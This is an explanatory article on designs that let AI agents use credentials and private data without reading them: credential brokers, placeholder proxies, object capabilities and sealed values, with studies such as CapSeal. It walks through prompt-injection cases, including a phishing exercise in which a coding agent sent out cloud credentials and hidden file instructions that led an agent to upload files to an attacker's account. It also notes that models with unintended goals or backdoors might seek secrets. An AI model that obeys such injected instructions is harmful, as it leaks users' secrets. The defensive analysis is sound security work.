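# Letting AI agents use resources they cannot read: designs and their limits

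## What does it mean to use something without reading it?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools in a loop. This work often depends on resources their owners would not want published. An agent that sends email needs access to a mail account, one that studies hospital admissions needs patient records, and one that repairs software may need tests that it could cheat on if it saw them. The easiest way to supply such a resource is to give the agent a copy, but the agent could then disclose it, by mistake or because somebody tricked it.

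Since the 1960s, computer scientists have designed mechanisms that let a program use a resource without reading it, and engineers now apply the same idea to AI agents. Some designs give the password to a trusted program, which the agent has to ask to use it. Others keep private data in a store that releases only results computed from it, shield a computer's memory from its operator, or compute on data that stays encrypted throughout. All of these designs assume that permission to use a resource need not include permission to read it.

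### How a secret gets into an agent and out again

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a hybrid of ordinary software and one or more language models. The model plans and produces text, and tools connect it to the outside world. Retrieval tools bring information in, such as by opening a file. Execution tools change something, such as by sending an email or running a command. To update a file, an agent calls one tool to read it, generates the new content and calls another tool to write it back.

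The model works from its context, the text it receives at one time, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, any documents and the results of earlier tool calls. The surrounding software sends this text to the model, runs whatever tool call the model writes, appends the result and sends the longer text back. So if an agent opens a configuration file that contains a password, the password becomes part of the text from which the model generates everything that follows, and nothing prevents the model from repeating it. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), a design for keeping credentials away from agents, points out that a model can also summarise, paraphrase or transform a credential, and that the result can leave through the parameters of a tool call, a log or instructions for a later step. A filter that searches outgoing text for the exact string will miss a transformed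 copy.

Developers often run an agent's code in a sandbox, a restricted environment with limits on files and network access. In the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic describes sandboxes of different strengths, from operating system restrictions on a single process to virtual machines with their own kernel. However strong the sandbox, the agent can read a key stored inside it and send data to any destination that the network rules allow. Even read-only access to a folder of source code can expose credentials, because programmers leave them in such folders. For deployments that need high security, Anthropic therefore suggests keeping credentials outside the sandbox, where a separate program adds them to the agent's outgoing requests. A trusted program that holds a secret and uses it on the agent's behalf is called a broker.

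An agent can leak a secret by mistake, but the better-known cause is prompt injection, in which somebody places instructions in material that the model reads and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The cybersecurity news outlet The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling an automated screening system to approve the application. Kim and colleagues call this indirect injection, because the attacker never deals with the agent and only writes something that the agent will later retrieve. Direct injection enters through the user's own input. Attackers can also write instructions into a tool's name or description, which the model reads when it decides what to call. The incidents that Kim and colleagues list include prompt injections that opened private code repositories on GitHub.

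Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated", as ITPro reported in *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. This is because current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, according to the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published in December 2025. The model treats both as text from which to predict the next token, a short piece of text. The centre advises security teams to regard the model as a confusable deputy, a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its legitimate authority. If the NCSC is right, a designer should assume that an attacker will sometimes steer the agent, and should ask what the agent can access when that happens.

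An agent very often has a bearer credential. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the internet standard on the subject, define a bearer token as one that everyone who possesses it can use in the same ways. The holder can use it by presenting the string, without proving knowledge of a separate cryptographic key. The client sends the string with every request, so ordinary use also spreads copies of it. The standard describes how to put the token in a web address but advises against it, because servers are very likely to log the address. Tokens can expire (the standard's sample response sets a lifetime of 3,600 seconds), which limits how long a stolen token works but not who can use it in the meantime. Jin and colleagues argue that a bearer credential is unsafe with any component that is "both semantically steerable and externally connected", and an agent is both.

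### Three permissions

Anyone who holds a password can use it, read it and pass it on. Using a resource means causing an operation that depends on it and receiving the outcome. Reading it means learning its content well enough to reproduce it. Passing it on means enabling another party to use or read it.

In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder use an airline reservation clerk to illustrate the difference between using and reading. The clerk uses the passenger list to make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, but has no authority to print it. A police request for the list has to go to the right level of management.

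Anyone who has read a digital secret, such as a key, can use it from another machine and pass copies to anyone. Permission to use a secret or pass it on does not imply permission to read it, so most protective designs begin by removing permission to read. This does not wholly prevent passing on, because a program that can use a key without reading it can still perform operations at the request of someone who has no permission and give them the results.

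A hardware security module is the clearest example of using a secret without reading it. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *hardware security module* as a physical device that safeguards and manages cryptographic keys and provides cryptographic processing. Suppose a company keeps the private key for signing its software in such a device. The signer calculates a digital signature from a message and the private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The company's release program sends the module a message and a handle, which is a reference that identifies the key without containing it. The module calculates the signature internally and returns it, and the program receives no information that would let it make another signature without the module.

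Many such devices follow PKCS #11, an interface maintained by the standards body OASIS, which has separate settings for the three permissions. One flag records whether a key can be used for signing. Another marks the key as sensitive, which means the device must not reveal its secret parts in plaintext outside the device. A third marks it as extractable, which allows the device to "wrap" the key, or encrypt it under another key for export. A key that is both sensitive and extractable can therefore move to a second device without any person or program reading it on the way. Other flags record whether the key has always been sensitive and whether it has never been extractable. This history matters because someone may have copied the key while it was readable. An owner can also require a PIN before each use, so that access to the device does not allow unlimited signing.

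Without that last setting, a program with permission to sign can get a signature on a malicious update as easily as on a genuine one, because the module protects the key but doesn't check what it signs. The owner can still stop an intruder who signs through the device by cutting the connection, whereas an intruder who has copied the key can keep signing until everyone stops trusting that key. This advantage depends on the device working as intended, and key-holding devices have had flaws.

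### Origins, 1966 to 1975

These distinctions grew out of time-sharing, the practice of running several people's programs on one large computer. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Dennis and Van Horn proposed in 1966 that each running computation should have a list of capabilities. Each capability points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and states what the computation may do with it. For a segment, X allows the computation to execute it as a procedure, and R allows it to read the segment as data. XR allows both, and RW and XRW add writing. A computation with X alone can run code that it cannot inspect. A separate mark shows ownership, and a segment's owner can grant or deny other computations access to it. The scheme therefore had separate marks for use, reading and passing on, although ownership also included the power to delete.

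In this scheme, a program gives a capability's position in the program's list, say number 5, instead of handling the capability directly. The supervisor, the trusted core of the system, looks up what number 5 refers to. The number is useless to a program with a different list, whereas a bearer token works for anyone who has its characters.

Morris (1973), in *Protection in Programming Languages*, moved the idea from the operating system into the programming language. One of his devices is the procedure that users can learn about only by running it. His smallest example returns the number of times that anyone has called it, and keeps the counter where no caller can reach it. The other device is the seal. Calling a function named Createseal produces a fresh pair of operations, Sealᵢ and Unsealᵢ, where i is a serial number. They work as follows:

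- Sealᵢ(x) gives a new object x′.
- Unsealᵢ(x′) gives back x.
- Any other operation on x′ causes an error, and so does applying Unsealᵢ to something that Sealᵢ did not produce.

A program without Unsealᵢ can store x′, hand it to other programs and receive it back without examining it. An agent that carries a confidential record from one tool to another without reading it is in much the same position. Morris noticed that the pair both limits access, because only the holder of Unsealᵢ can look inside, and authenticates, because a successful unsealing proves that the object came from Sealᵢ. If the programmer makes Sealᵢ public and keeps Unsealᵢ private, anybody can send information that only one recipient can open.

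Morris was more concerned with bugs than with spies. He argued that a program with undiscovered errors might as well have been written by a malicious enemy, even when one person wrote all the programs. The argument also applies to agents. The owner of a secret often cannot tell whether an agent that leaked it was under attack or confused, and needs protection in both cases.

Saltzer and Schroeder drew eight design principles from this first decade of experience, and two of them come up often in work on agents. Under least privilege, every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. An agent that files reports in one code repository should not hold a token for all of them. Under complete mediation, the system should check that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, and designers should distrust shortcuts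 that remember the result of an earlier check. A broker that guards a key provides little protection if the agent can open a file containing a second copy.

They also explain why the effort goes into withholding information before its release. A system can try to control what a recipient does with information afterward, as when a tax adviser receives a client's income figures and must not sell them to a mailing-list firm. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "putting strings on information", and found in 1975 that few computer systems attempted it and that their mechanisms were incomplete.

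### Hidden from whom?

A resource can be hidden from one party and visible to another. A key held by a broker is hidden from the agent, but the broker can read it. Morris's seals protect against other programs written in the same language, but not against a person who can inspect the computer's memory. A description of each design therefore has to say whom it hides the resource from, and five adversaries cover most cases.

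The attacker with the least access is an outsider who plants instructions. This person cannot log in to anything and can only write web pages, documents or tool descriptions and hope the agent reads them. Kim and colleagues regard this position as the most constrained of those they consider, but still highly realistic.

If training has left a model with goals its owner did not intend, the agent may look for a way to a secret without any outside attacker. It may do so across many tasks, with no planted text for a filter to detect. Kim and colleagues describe a related case, in which an attacker poisons the model so that it carries a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. A design that withholds the secret from the agent altogether does not depend on identifying which of these is happening.

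The host operator controls the machine and system software on which the agent or the model runs. The operator may be a cloud company, a dishonest employee of one, or an intruder who has taken over the operating system, and can normally read whatever is in memory. Jin and colleagues explicitly exclude this adversary by assuming that nobody hostile has full administrative control of the machine. Under that assumption, CapSeal hides the credential from the agent and from anyone who steers it.

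Secrets moved out of the agent's reach still have to be stored somewhere, and the broker that holds them can be compromised. A broker may hold the credentials of many agents. Jin and colleagues call their own broker a high-value target and propose hardening it with special hardware.

Finally, a user can learn about a resource from its outputs, without direct access to it and by asking only permitted questions. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a system that reveals statistics about a set of data but no individual entry, and they note that statistical tests might still recover information. For example, if ten employees earn 50,000 on average, and nine of them average 49,000, the tenth earns 500,000 − 441,000 = 59,000.

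One party can hold several of these positions. A cloud company that rents out both the machine and the broker is both the host operator and a potential compromised broker, so a design that trusts either one trusts the company.

The table applies the question to the main families of designs. An object capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and authorises its use. Confidential computing runs code in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area whose memory the machine's operator should not be able to read. Fully homomorphic encryption allows general computation on encrypted data, and secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. A model's weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

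| Family of designs | Who holds the resource | Who uses it | Who cannot read it, if the design works as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential broker | The broker, outside the sandbox | The broker, at the agent's request | The agent and anyone who steers it |
| Object capabilities | The program behind the reference | The agent, through the operations on offer | The agent, if no operation returns the content |
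| Hidden data or tests | A separate store or test-runner | Code outside the model, at the agent's request | The model that plans the work |
| Confidential computing | Code in a trusted execution environment | The same code | The host operator |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | The data's owner has the key, a server has the encrypted data | The server | The server |
| Secure multiparty computation | Several parties, each with an input or a share | The parties jointly | Each party, as regards the others' inputs, unless too many collude |
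| Protected model weights | The model's provider, on guarded machines | Those machines, when a request arrives | Whoever sends the request, including an agent that runs on the model |

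## How can an agent call a service without holding its key?

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal security exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher set out to steal an employee's cloud credentials through Claude Code. The researcher emailed the employee an ordinary request for help, with a prompt to paste. Most of the prompt read like routine set-up instructions, but one step was to read the file holding the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. The employee launched Claude Code with the prompt. The agent sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt.

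The figure comes from a single prompt, so it does not measure how often prompt injection works. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers got past the model Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. The phished prompt succeeded far more often because it came from the user. Anthropic's filters compare what the agent does with what the user wants, and here the user had asked for every step. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed the same script, and concludes that only protections outside the agent could have prevented the leak, by blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach. A credential broker does the latter while still letting the agent do work that requires the credentials.

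### Pushing code with the token in the sandbox

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug and push the result to GitHub, where the team keeps its code. Pushing means uploading the changes with git, the standard program for tracking versions of code. GitHub accepts the upload only if the request includes a valid token.

The simplest arrangement is to put the token in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to the programs the agent starts. When the agent runs the push command, Git reads the token from the variable and sends it to GitHub in an encrypted request. The language model need not see the token. However, every other command in the sandbox can read the same variable, so instructions planted in a bug report could lead the agent to print the token or send it elsewhere. Whoever received it could use it from another machine, on every repository it covers,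 until somebody revoked it.

Anthropic's Managed Agents, which entered public beta in April 2026, runs customers' agents on the company's servers. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an early design kept credentials in the same container as the code that Claude wrote. An attacker needed only a prompt injection that made Claude look around the container to steal the tokens, and could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions and give those sessions work. The engineers considered that narrower token permissions would rely on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and that such assumptions weaken as models improve. They instead moved the tokens to where the code Claude wrote couldn't reach them.

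### The same push through a broker

Claude Code on the web, a version of the coding agent that runs in the cloud, sends each push through a proxy, a program that stands between the sandbox and GitHub and acts as the broker. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) gives the sequence:

1. Git, inside the sandbox, sends the push to the proxy with a limited credential made for this purpose.
2. The proxy verifies that credential and examines the push, for example to check that it goes to the configured branch, the line of development on which the agent is working.
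3. If the push passes, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token.
4. The proxy sends the request on to GitHub.

A service can repeat parts of a request in its response, so credentials may need to be removed before the response reaches the agent. The broker in CapSeal does this.

An attacker who takes over the agent can still push bad code to the working branch, but the proxy refuses pushes to any other branch. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, requests to GitHub's API reach only the repositories attached to the session. The attacker also can't steal the real token, because Anthropic keeps it encrypted on its own servers and it never enters the virtual machine where the session runs.

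Encryption makes the four steps harder to implement. Most services use HTTPS, which encrypts a request all the way from the sender to the service, so an ordinary proxy on the route can't read the request or add a token to it. Anthropic's deployment guide describes two solutions. The developer can give the agent a tool that passes its request to a service outside the sandbox, which makes the authenticated connection itself. Alternatively, the proxy can decrypt the traffic, add the credential and encrypt it again. Programs in the sandbox will accept this only if the developer installs the proxy's certificate there, and some programs ignore the proxy settings and try to connect directly.

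### Placeholders

A git proxy works only for git, and an agent may need dozens of services. Many command-line programs read a key from an environment variable, so several companies now put a fake key there. In OpenAI's example, the developer stores a GitHub token in a vault, which accepts secrets but never returns them. In the sandbox, the variable GITHUB_TOKEN holds a placeholder. The agent runs a command that copies the variable into a request header, as it would with a real token, and a proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token before the request goes to api.github.com. If the agent prints the variable, it sees only the placeholder.

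One list contains the hosts the sandbox may connect to, and a second contains the hosts for which the proxy will supply the secret. An agent could therefore browse fifty documentation sites while the proxy sends its GitHub token only to GitHub.

Anthropic later added the same mechanism to Managed Agents. The command-line tools of Notion and Sentry are among those that work with it, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. Docker, whose software runs programs in containers, does the swap on the user's own computer. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, a proxy on that computer looks up the credential and overwrites the authentication header, and the sandbox contains only a dummy value such as "proxy-managed".

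A placeholder works only for a secret that is sent in a request. OpenAI warns that a placeholder cannot supply the secret for a computation in the sandbox, such as signing a request. It advises developers to keep such a key in their own application and give the agent a tool that performs the operation. The application then serves the same purpose as a hardware security module. Deleting a secret from OpenAI's vault doesn't revoke it at the service that issued it or stop a running session.

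A secret's exposure also depends on the developer's settings. According to *Credentials*, Anthropic's technical reference for its vaults, a developer can limit a secret to at most 16 hosts or choose "unrestricted", which supplies it to any host the sandbox can reach. The developer also chooses whether the proxy replaces placeholders in a request's headers, its body or both. Replacing them in the body adds a risk because many services store the body as content. If the agent could later read that content, it would have the secret.

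Both companies' vaults list allowed hosts but not paths, so a token approved for api.github.com works for every operation GitHub allows it. Even when the proxy checks the host correctly, an agent can still send data to an attacker's account on an approved host. An outside party reported such a case in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, whose sandbox needed access to Anthropic's own API. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the traffic because the destination was on its list. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that passes requests to its API only if they carry the session's own token.

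### Is the secret absent, or does the agent merely not handle it?

Descriptions of these products often say the agent "never sees" a credential, which can mean several things, two of which apply to Managed Agents. For most outside tools, Managed Agents uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The agent calls a tool by name. A proxy receives the call with a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credential from a vault and calls the outside service. The credential does not enter the sandbox or the harness, the program that runs the model in its loop.

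For git, Managed Agents uses each repository's access token to copy the code into the sandbox when a session starts, then wires the token "into the local git remote", the setting that tells git where to push. Push and pull then work without the agent handling the token. Anthropic presents both methods as ways to make tokens unreachable from the sandbox, but in describing the git method, it doesn't say where the token is stored. In an ordinary installation, a token written into a remote sits in a plain-text configuration file that any program with access to the repository can read. If Managed Agents stores it that way, the agent could still read the token, even though it doesn't need to.

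Environment variables are another source of confusion, because they can hold either a placeholder or a real key. Claude Code on the web keeps the GitHub token outside the sandbox, but any other value that a user enters in its environment settings, such as a database password, becomes an ordinary variable that every command can read. As of July 2026, these environments had no dedicated store for secrets, and Anthropic told users not to put API keys in them.

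Keeping a secret out of the sandbox also doesn't control who can ask the broker to use it. In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, a review on a personal security blog from the time of the launch, hi120ki pointed out that everyone with API access to a workspace could use the credentials stored there. For example, Bob could start a session with Alice's vault and read her Notion pages through the agent without learning her token. The broker would then be a confused deputy, using Alice's authority on Bob's behalf. The reviewer's remedy was a separate interface that lets users register only their own credentials and picks the right vault for each session.

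### Should the agent get a temporary token instead?

A proxy has to handle every request. Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, weighs this drawback against two alternatives. The document is an internet draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Hartman, of the SANS Institute, submitted it as an individual in March 2026. The IETF has not endorsed it, and it expires on 30 September 2026.

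Model A is the proxy already described. Hartman considers it the strongest form of isolation, and it works with any service. But each call takes two network hops, the proxy must handle the format of every service behind it, and all the agents stop working if the proxy fails.

In Model B, the broker uses the long-lived credential to obtain a new token that has narrower permissions and expires within seconds or minutes. It gives this token to the agent, which calls the service directly. The major cloud providers already issue such tokens, and GitHub can issue one that covers only selected repositories. In Model C, the broker gives the agent the long-lived credential itself and schedules its revocation. If the revocation fails, the credential stays valid indefinitely, so Hartman accepts this model only for old services that offer nothing better.

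Hartman recommends Model B as the primary choice, although the agent then holds a real credential. In the push example, a hijacked agent could send its GitHub token to an attacker, who could use it until it expired, with no proxy to check the branch. To make a stolen token less useful, Hartman has the agent create a pair of cryptographic keys. The broker binds the token to the public key, and the agent signs each request with the private key. A token that leaks through a log is then useless without the private key. The protection fails if the attacker also extracts the private key, which is in the agent's memory along with the token.

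The draft also gives the broker separate components for approving requests and delivering credentials, so an intruder who takes over one does not automatically control the other. The agent states which service and action it wants and why, but the approving component must ignore the reason, because a hijacked agent could write a persuasive one. The component instead bases its decision on the agent's identity, the written policy and past behaviour. The broker approves low-risk requests automatically in under 10 milliseconds and sends riskier ones to a person. By default, it refuses those if nobody answers within five minutes. It also stops issuing credentials if the audit log fails.

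A compromised agent may try to bypass the broker. Hartman therefore wants the network to block direct connections from agents to the services, instead of relying on the agent to cooperate. This advice suits Model A better than Model B, which needs direct connections to work. Hartman also suggests a filter that inspects outgoing traffic and checks the tokens. This would reconcile the advice with Model B, but it brings back part of the proxy that Model B was meant to avoid.

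The threat Hartman rates as critical is a compromise of the broker. A broker protects secrets from the agent by gathering them in one place, and even in a careful design it briefly holds the long-lived credential in memory. The draft cites a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for many AI providers and forwards their requests. Attackers inserted credential-stealing code into its published packages, and the wider campaign took an estimated 300 gigabytes or more of compressed credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. Anthropic lists LiteLLM among the existing proxies that developers can use to keep credentials from agents.

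The table sets the arrangements side by side for an attacker who controls everything the agent does but has not broken into the broker.

| Arrangement | What the sandbox contains | What the attacker can take away |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary environment variable or credentials file | The real, often long-lived secret | The secret |
| Token wired into the git remote (Managed Agents) | Possibly the real token, in git's configuration | The token, if programs in the sandbox can read that configuration |
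| Temporary token (CB4A, Model B) | A real token with narrow permissions | The token until it expires, if its signing key leaks too or it has none |
| Git proxy (Claude Code on the web) | A limited credential for the proxy | A credential that gives at most what the proxy allows |
| Placeholder (OpenAI, Anthropic, Docker) | A meaningless string | Nothing usable elsewhere |
| Vault and proxy for MCP tools (Managed Agents) | No credential for the outside service | No credential for the outside service |

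In every row the attacker can still make the agent ask for things it has permission to do.

### CapSeal's protocol and test

Jin and colleagues built and tested a broker that checks much more than the host. In CapSeal, published in April 2026, a request passes through six stages:

1. The agent's process registers a session, and the broker learns from the operating system which process is calling, so the agent can't claim another identity.
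2. The agent asks for a handle for a particular purpose, such as sending one type of request to one address.
3. A policy engine grants the handle, refuses it or demands further approval.
4. The agent invokes the handle and supplies the content of the request.
5. The broker checks the request, adds the secret and carries out the action.
6. The broker produces evidence of the transaction for a log that reveals tampering.

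A handle for a web request fixes the method, host and path, and can fix the structure of the body. For a model provider's chat service, it might allow only well-formed chat requests. The broker rejects any authentication headers the agent supplies. Each invocation carries a sequence number, a one-time value and a timestamp, so nobody can reuse a recorded request. The handle does not work outside its session.

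CapSeal treats SSH, the usual protocol for running commands on a remote machine, more strictly. Programmers often let a program use an SSH key through a forwarding service, which signs whatever the program submits without revealing the key. Jin and colleagues rejected forwarding because it would still give the agent a powerful channel that is hard to limit. Their broker accepts only commands that match an approved template, runs them itself, and checks the remote machine's key against one recorded in advance. Existing tools that depend on forwarding need to be adapted.

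The CapSeal paper compares its system with two baselines that gave the agent the credential directly. Scripts with fixed prompts ran three kinds of task over both HTTP (the protocol for ordinary web requests) and SSH: a legitimate request, an attempt to make the agent reveal the credential, and an attempt to use the credential outside its permitted scope.

| Outcome | Baselines, HTTP | CapSeal, HTTP | Baselines, SSH | CapSeal, SSH |
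|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential leaked | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Out-of-scope use succeeded | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate task completed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The systems differed only in HTTP leakage. This difference is expected from the design, since an agent can't reveal a key it doesn't have. The SSH credential never leaked from the baselines, so that part of the test can't show whether the broker helps. No unauthorised action succeeded in the baselines either, so the experiment can't show whether CapSeal's detailed checks reduce misuse. They may well do so, but testing this would require a baseline in which misuse sometimes succeeds.

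CapSeal added little delay. The median web request took 0.160 milliseconds directly and 0.309 through the broker, a difference of 0.149 milliseconds. For SSH, the broker added 0.208 milliseconds on a median of 7.470. Jin and colleagues also reconstructed two other published defences, which added 0.232 and 0.736 milliseconds to web requests. Each median comes from 500 trials. The tests used local services and left out the language model, so the figures measure the time taken by the checks themselves. A broker elsewhere on the network would add travel time.

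### The Corvic study

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested Corvic Security Vault, a commercial product made by their employer, Corvic AI. The agent's code receives the name of a connector, which is a stored record that links a credential to one service. When the code sends a request to that service's address, the system adds the credential.

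On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments inside the product's sandbox, each with a single connector. They wrote down the expected result of each probe beforehand. They also paired requests that should succeed with requests that should get no credential, because a sandbox without any network connection would otherwise have passed most of the tests. All 16 probes gave the expected result:

- A request to GitHub succeeded as an authenticated user, although the code that sent it contained no credential and its own copy of the request had no authentication header.
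- None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables contained anything that looked like a secret, and none of 12 common locations for credential files existed.
- Three public services that repeat back whatever they receive showed no sign of the credential.
- A request to OpenAI's API failed for lack of authentication, even while the GitHub connector was attached.
- Two addresses from which cloud machines can often obtain credentials of their own did not respond.

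One connector, for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's economic database, FRED, failed because someone had configured it to send the key in a header. FRED requires the key as a parameter in the web address, so it rejected the request. Nothing leaked, and Kenney and colleagues counted this as a functional failure, separate from the 16 security probes. The vault stored the key safely but did not check that the connector would send it in the form FRED required.

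The probes checked for secrets in places where careless designs leave them. They did not include an adaptive attacker or a language model under prompt injection. Kenney and colleagues also left out redirect chains, token capture during renewal, and attackers who control the service that legitimately receives the credential. They did not verify how the vault encrypts its contents or separates customers. They call the study small and purposive, and do not present 16 out of 16 as an estimate of reliability.

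They then rated eight threats with and without the vault. Each score is likelihood times impact, both rated from 1 to 5, so the maximum is 25.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| User pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Agent finds a credential in its environment | 20 | 4 |
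| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

These scores are estimates, not measurements, by people assessing their own employer's product. The ranking is still informative because the makers had little reason to exaggerate the risks that remain with the vault. Excessive permissions keep the highest score, at 15, because a token that can delete a repository can still do so when a broker attaches it to a request. Prompt injection stays at 12 because it influences which actions the agent chooses and can succeed without the secret.

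Kenney and colleagues recommend separate credentials for reading and writing, human approval for actions such as deletions and transfers, and a fixed check, outside the model, of each request's host, method, path and volume. They think the most valuable next experiment would be to run an established prompt-injection benchmark against an agent with a vault, because this would measure the remaining risk, which their table only estimates.

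## What do object capabilities add to hiding a key?

Kenney and colleagues rated a connector with too many permissions as the largest risk left once a vault had hidden the credentials. Object capabilities address that risk by having the programmer give the agent a reference to one thing, with only the operations the job needs, and make sure the agent cannot reach anything else.

### References that carry permission

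*Robust Composition*, Miller's doctoral thesis (2006), describes a system made of objects. Each object combines code with private state, which consists of references to other objects. Objects can affect one another only by sending messages along references. A reference identifies an object and gives both permission to use it and the means of doing so, and nobody can separate these functions. Miller calls a reference a capability if it leads to anything other than plain data. Data is excluded because anyone who can work out a number already has it.

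In an object-capability system, a program can get a reference to an object in only four ways. It had the reference when the system started, it created the object, its own creator gave it the reference when creating it, or another object that could already reach both the program and the object sent it the reference in a message. A language that enforces these rules has to exclude some common features. C++ breaks these rules by letting a program turn a number into a memory address, and ordinary Java breaks them by letting unconnected objects communicate through shared variables.

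Most operating systems instead use access lists, which record the users who may open each file. A program supplies the file's name, and the system checks whether the user running the program is on the list. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, because the program exercises a permission without selecting it, and compares it to a door that opens automatically for anyone allowed through. With a secret string, such as a bearer token, the program does select what to present, but the string can travel through any channel that carries text.

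| | Access list | Secret string | Object capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a program presents | The resource's name | The resource's name and the string | The reference |
| Who can pass access on | Usually the resource's owner, by editing the list | Anyone who has read the string, to anyone | A holder, but only to objects it can already reach |
| What an outsider gains from copied text | Nothing without a place on the list | Access | Nothing |

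### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Its customers could use a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, and could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The trouble developed in five steps:

1. Engineers changed the compiler to collect statistics about how people used the programming language, in a file called (SYSX)STAT.
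2. To let it write this file, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in its home directory, SYSX.
3. The company kept its billing records in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL.
4. A user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
5. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and let it write the output over the billing records.

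The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers added the licence elsewhere. Checking for the name (SYSX)BILL would have protected only one sensitive file, and banning all of SYSX would have blocked legitimate requests. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own permissions and the user's, but some applications soon needed more than two sets of permissions. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

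With capabilities, the compiler starts with a reference to the statistics file, which it uses to write statistics. The user gives it another reference for the debugging output file. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no such reference to give, and typing the file's name doesn't let the compiler write to it. The original error occurred because the user supplied the file's name and the compiler supplied the permission to write to it. A reference prevents this by combining the name and the permission.

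Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from a security company, finds the same fault in agents. An agent connected to a file server, a database, an email account and a shell holds all those permissions constantly, so an instruction in an email can trigger a shell command. Semgrep proposes that agents request a grant for each task, such as permission to read one folder of quarterly reports for a limited time. If the agent then follows an instruction in a report to delete all files, the server refuses because the agent has no grant for deletion. Semgrep reports no test of the proposal. Its suggested grants are also strings, so a leaked one might work for anyone who finds it, though only for a small task and a short time.

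### Narrowing, revoking and delegating

Programmers limit what a reference allows by wrapping it in another object that allows less. In the pseudocode below, `readOnly` makes an object with a single operation, and `revocable` makes a link that its creator can switch off.

```
function readOnly(file):
    return object with
        read():  return file.read()

function revocable(target):
    active = true
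    link = object with
        any message m:  if active, pass m to target; otherwise fail
    switch = object with
        off():  active = false
    return link, switch
```

An owner who wants an agent to summarise a report, and to be able to use a helper for translation, could then write:

```
link, switch = revocable(readOnly(report))
agent.summarise(link)       // the owner gives the agent the link
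    helper.translate(link)  // the agent gives it to a helper
switch.off()                // the link now fails for both
```

The agent can't change the report, because no message to `link` reaches the file's write operation. It can delegate to a helper by passing on the link, but it can't give the helper more access than it has itself. An access list would need a separate entry for the helper, and in practice such lists name user accounts, so they can't distinguish between programs running under the same account.

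The switch goes back to a 1974 design by Redell. Miller points out that if the target answers a message with a reference to another object, that reference has no switch. A membrane is a stronger wrapper that also wraps every reference passing through it in either direction, and one switch disables them all. Plain data passes through unwrapped, because nobody can revoke what a recipient already knows. In the example, the agent keeps whatever it read before the owner called `off()`.

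Revocation is also less certain across a network, because the message to turn off the link may never arrive if the connection fails. Miller proposes a switch that turns itself off when it loses contact with its owner, so unwanted access lasts no longer than the timeout.

Hiding a key stops an agent from reading it but doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. A broker can hide a GitHub token completely and still let the agent delete a repository with it. Object capabilities let an owner narrow a reference to limit what its holder can do, though the narrowed reference may still reveal data. The `readOnly` wrapper, for example, prevents changes but discloses the entire report. An owner who wants both protections needs an object that keeps the token in its private state and offers one narrow operation, such as pushing to a single branch. CapSeal's handles for web requests come close to this.

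A language model only reads and writes text, so it can't hold an object reference. The program that runs the agent has to hold the reference and let the model use a local name for it, such as `link`. The name works like a position in Dennis and Van Horn's capability lists and is useless to anyone outside that program.

### Sealed values and CHERI

Morris's seals let an agent carry a record that it can't read. In a capability system, sealing and unsealing are themselves capabilities, which a programmer can hand to different parties:

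```
seal, unseal = makeSealPair()
clinic.receive(seal)
billing.receive(unseal)

box = clinic.export(patient)   // the clinic seals the record
billing.charge(box)            // the agent passes on the box
```

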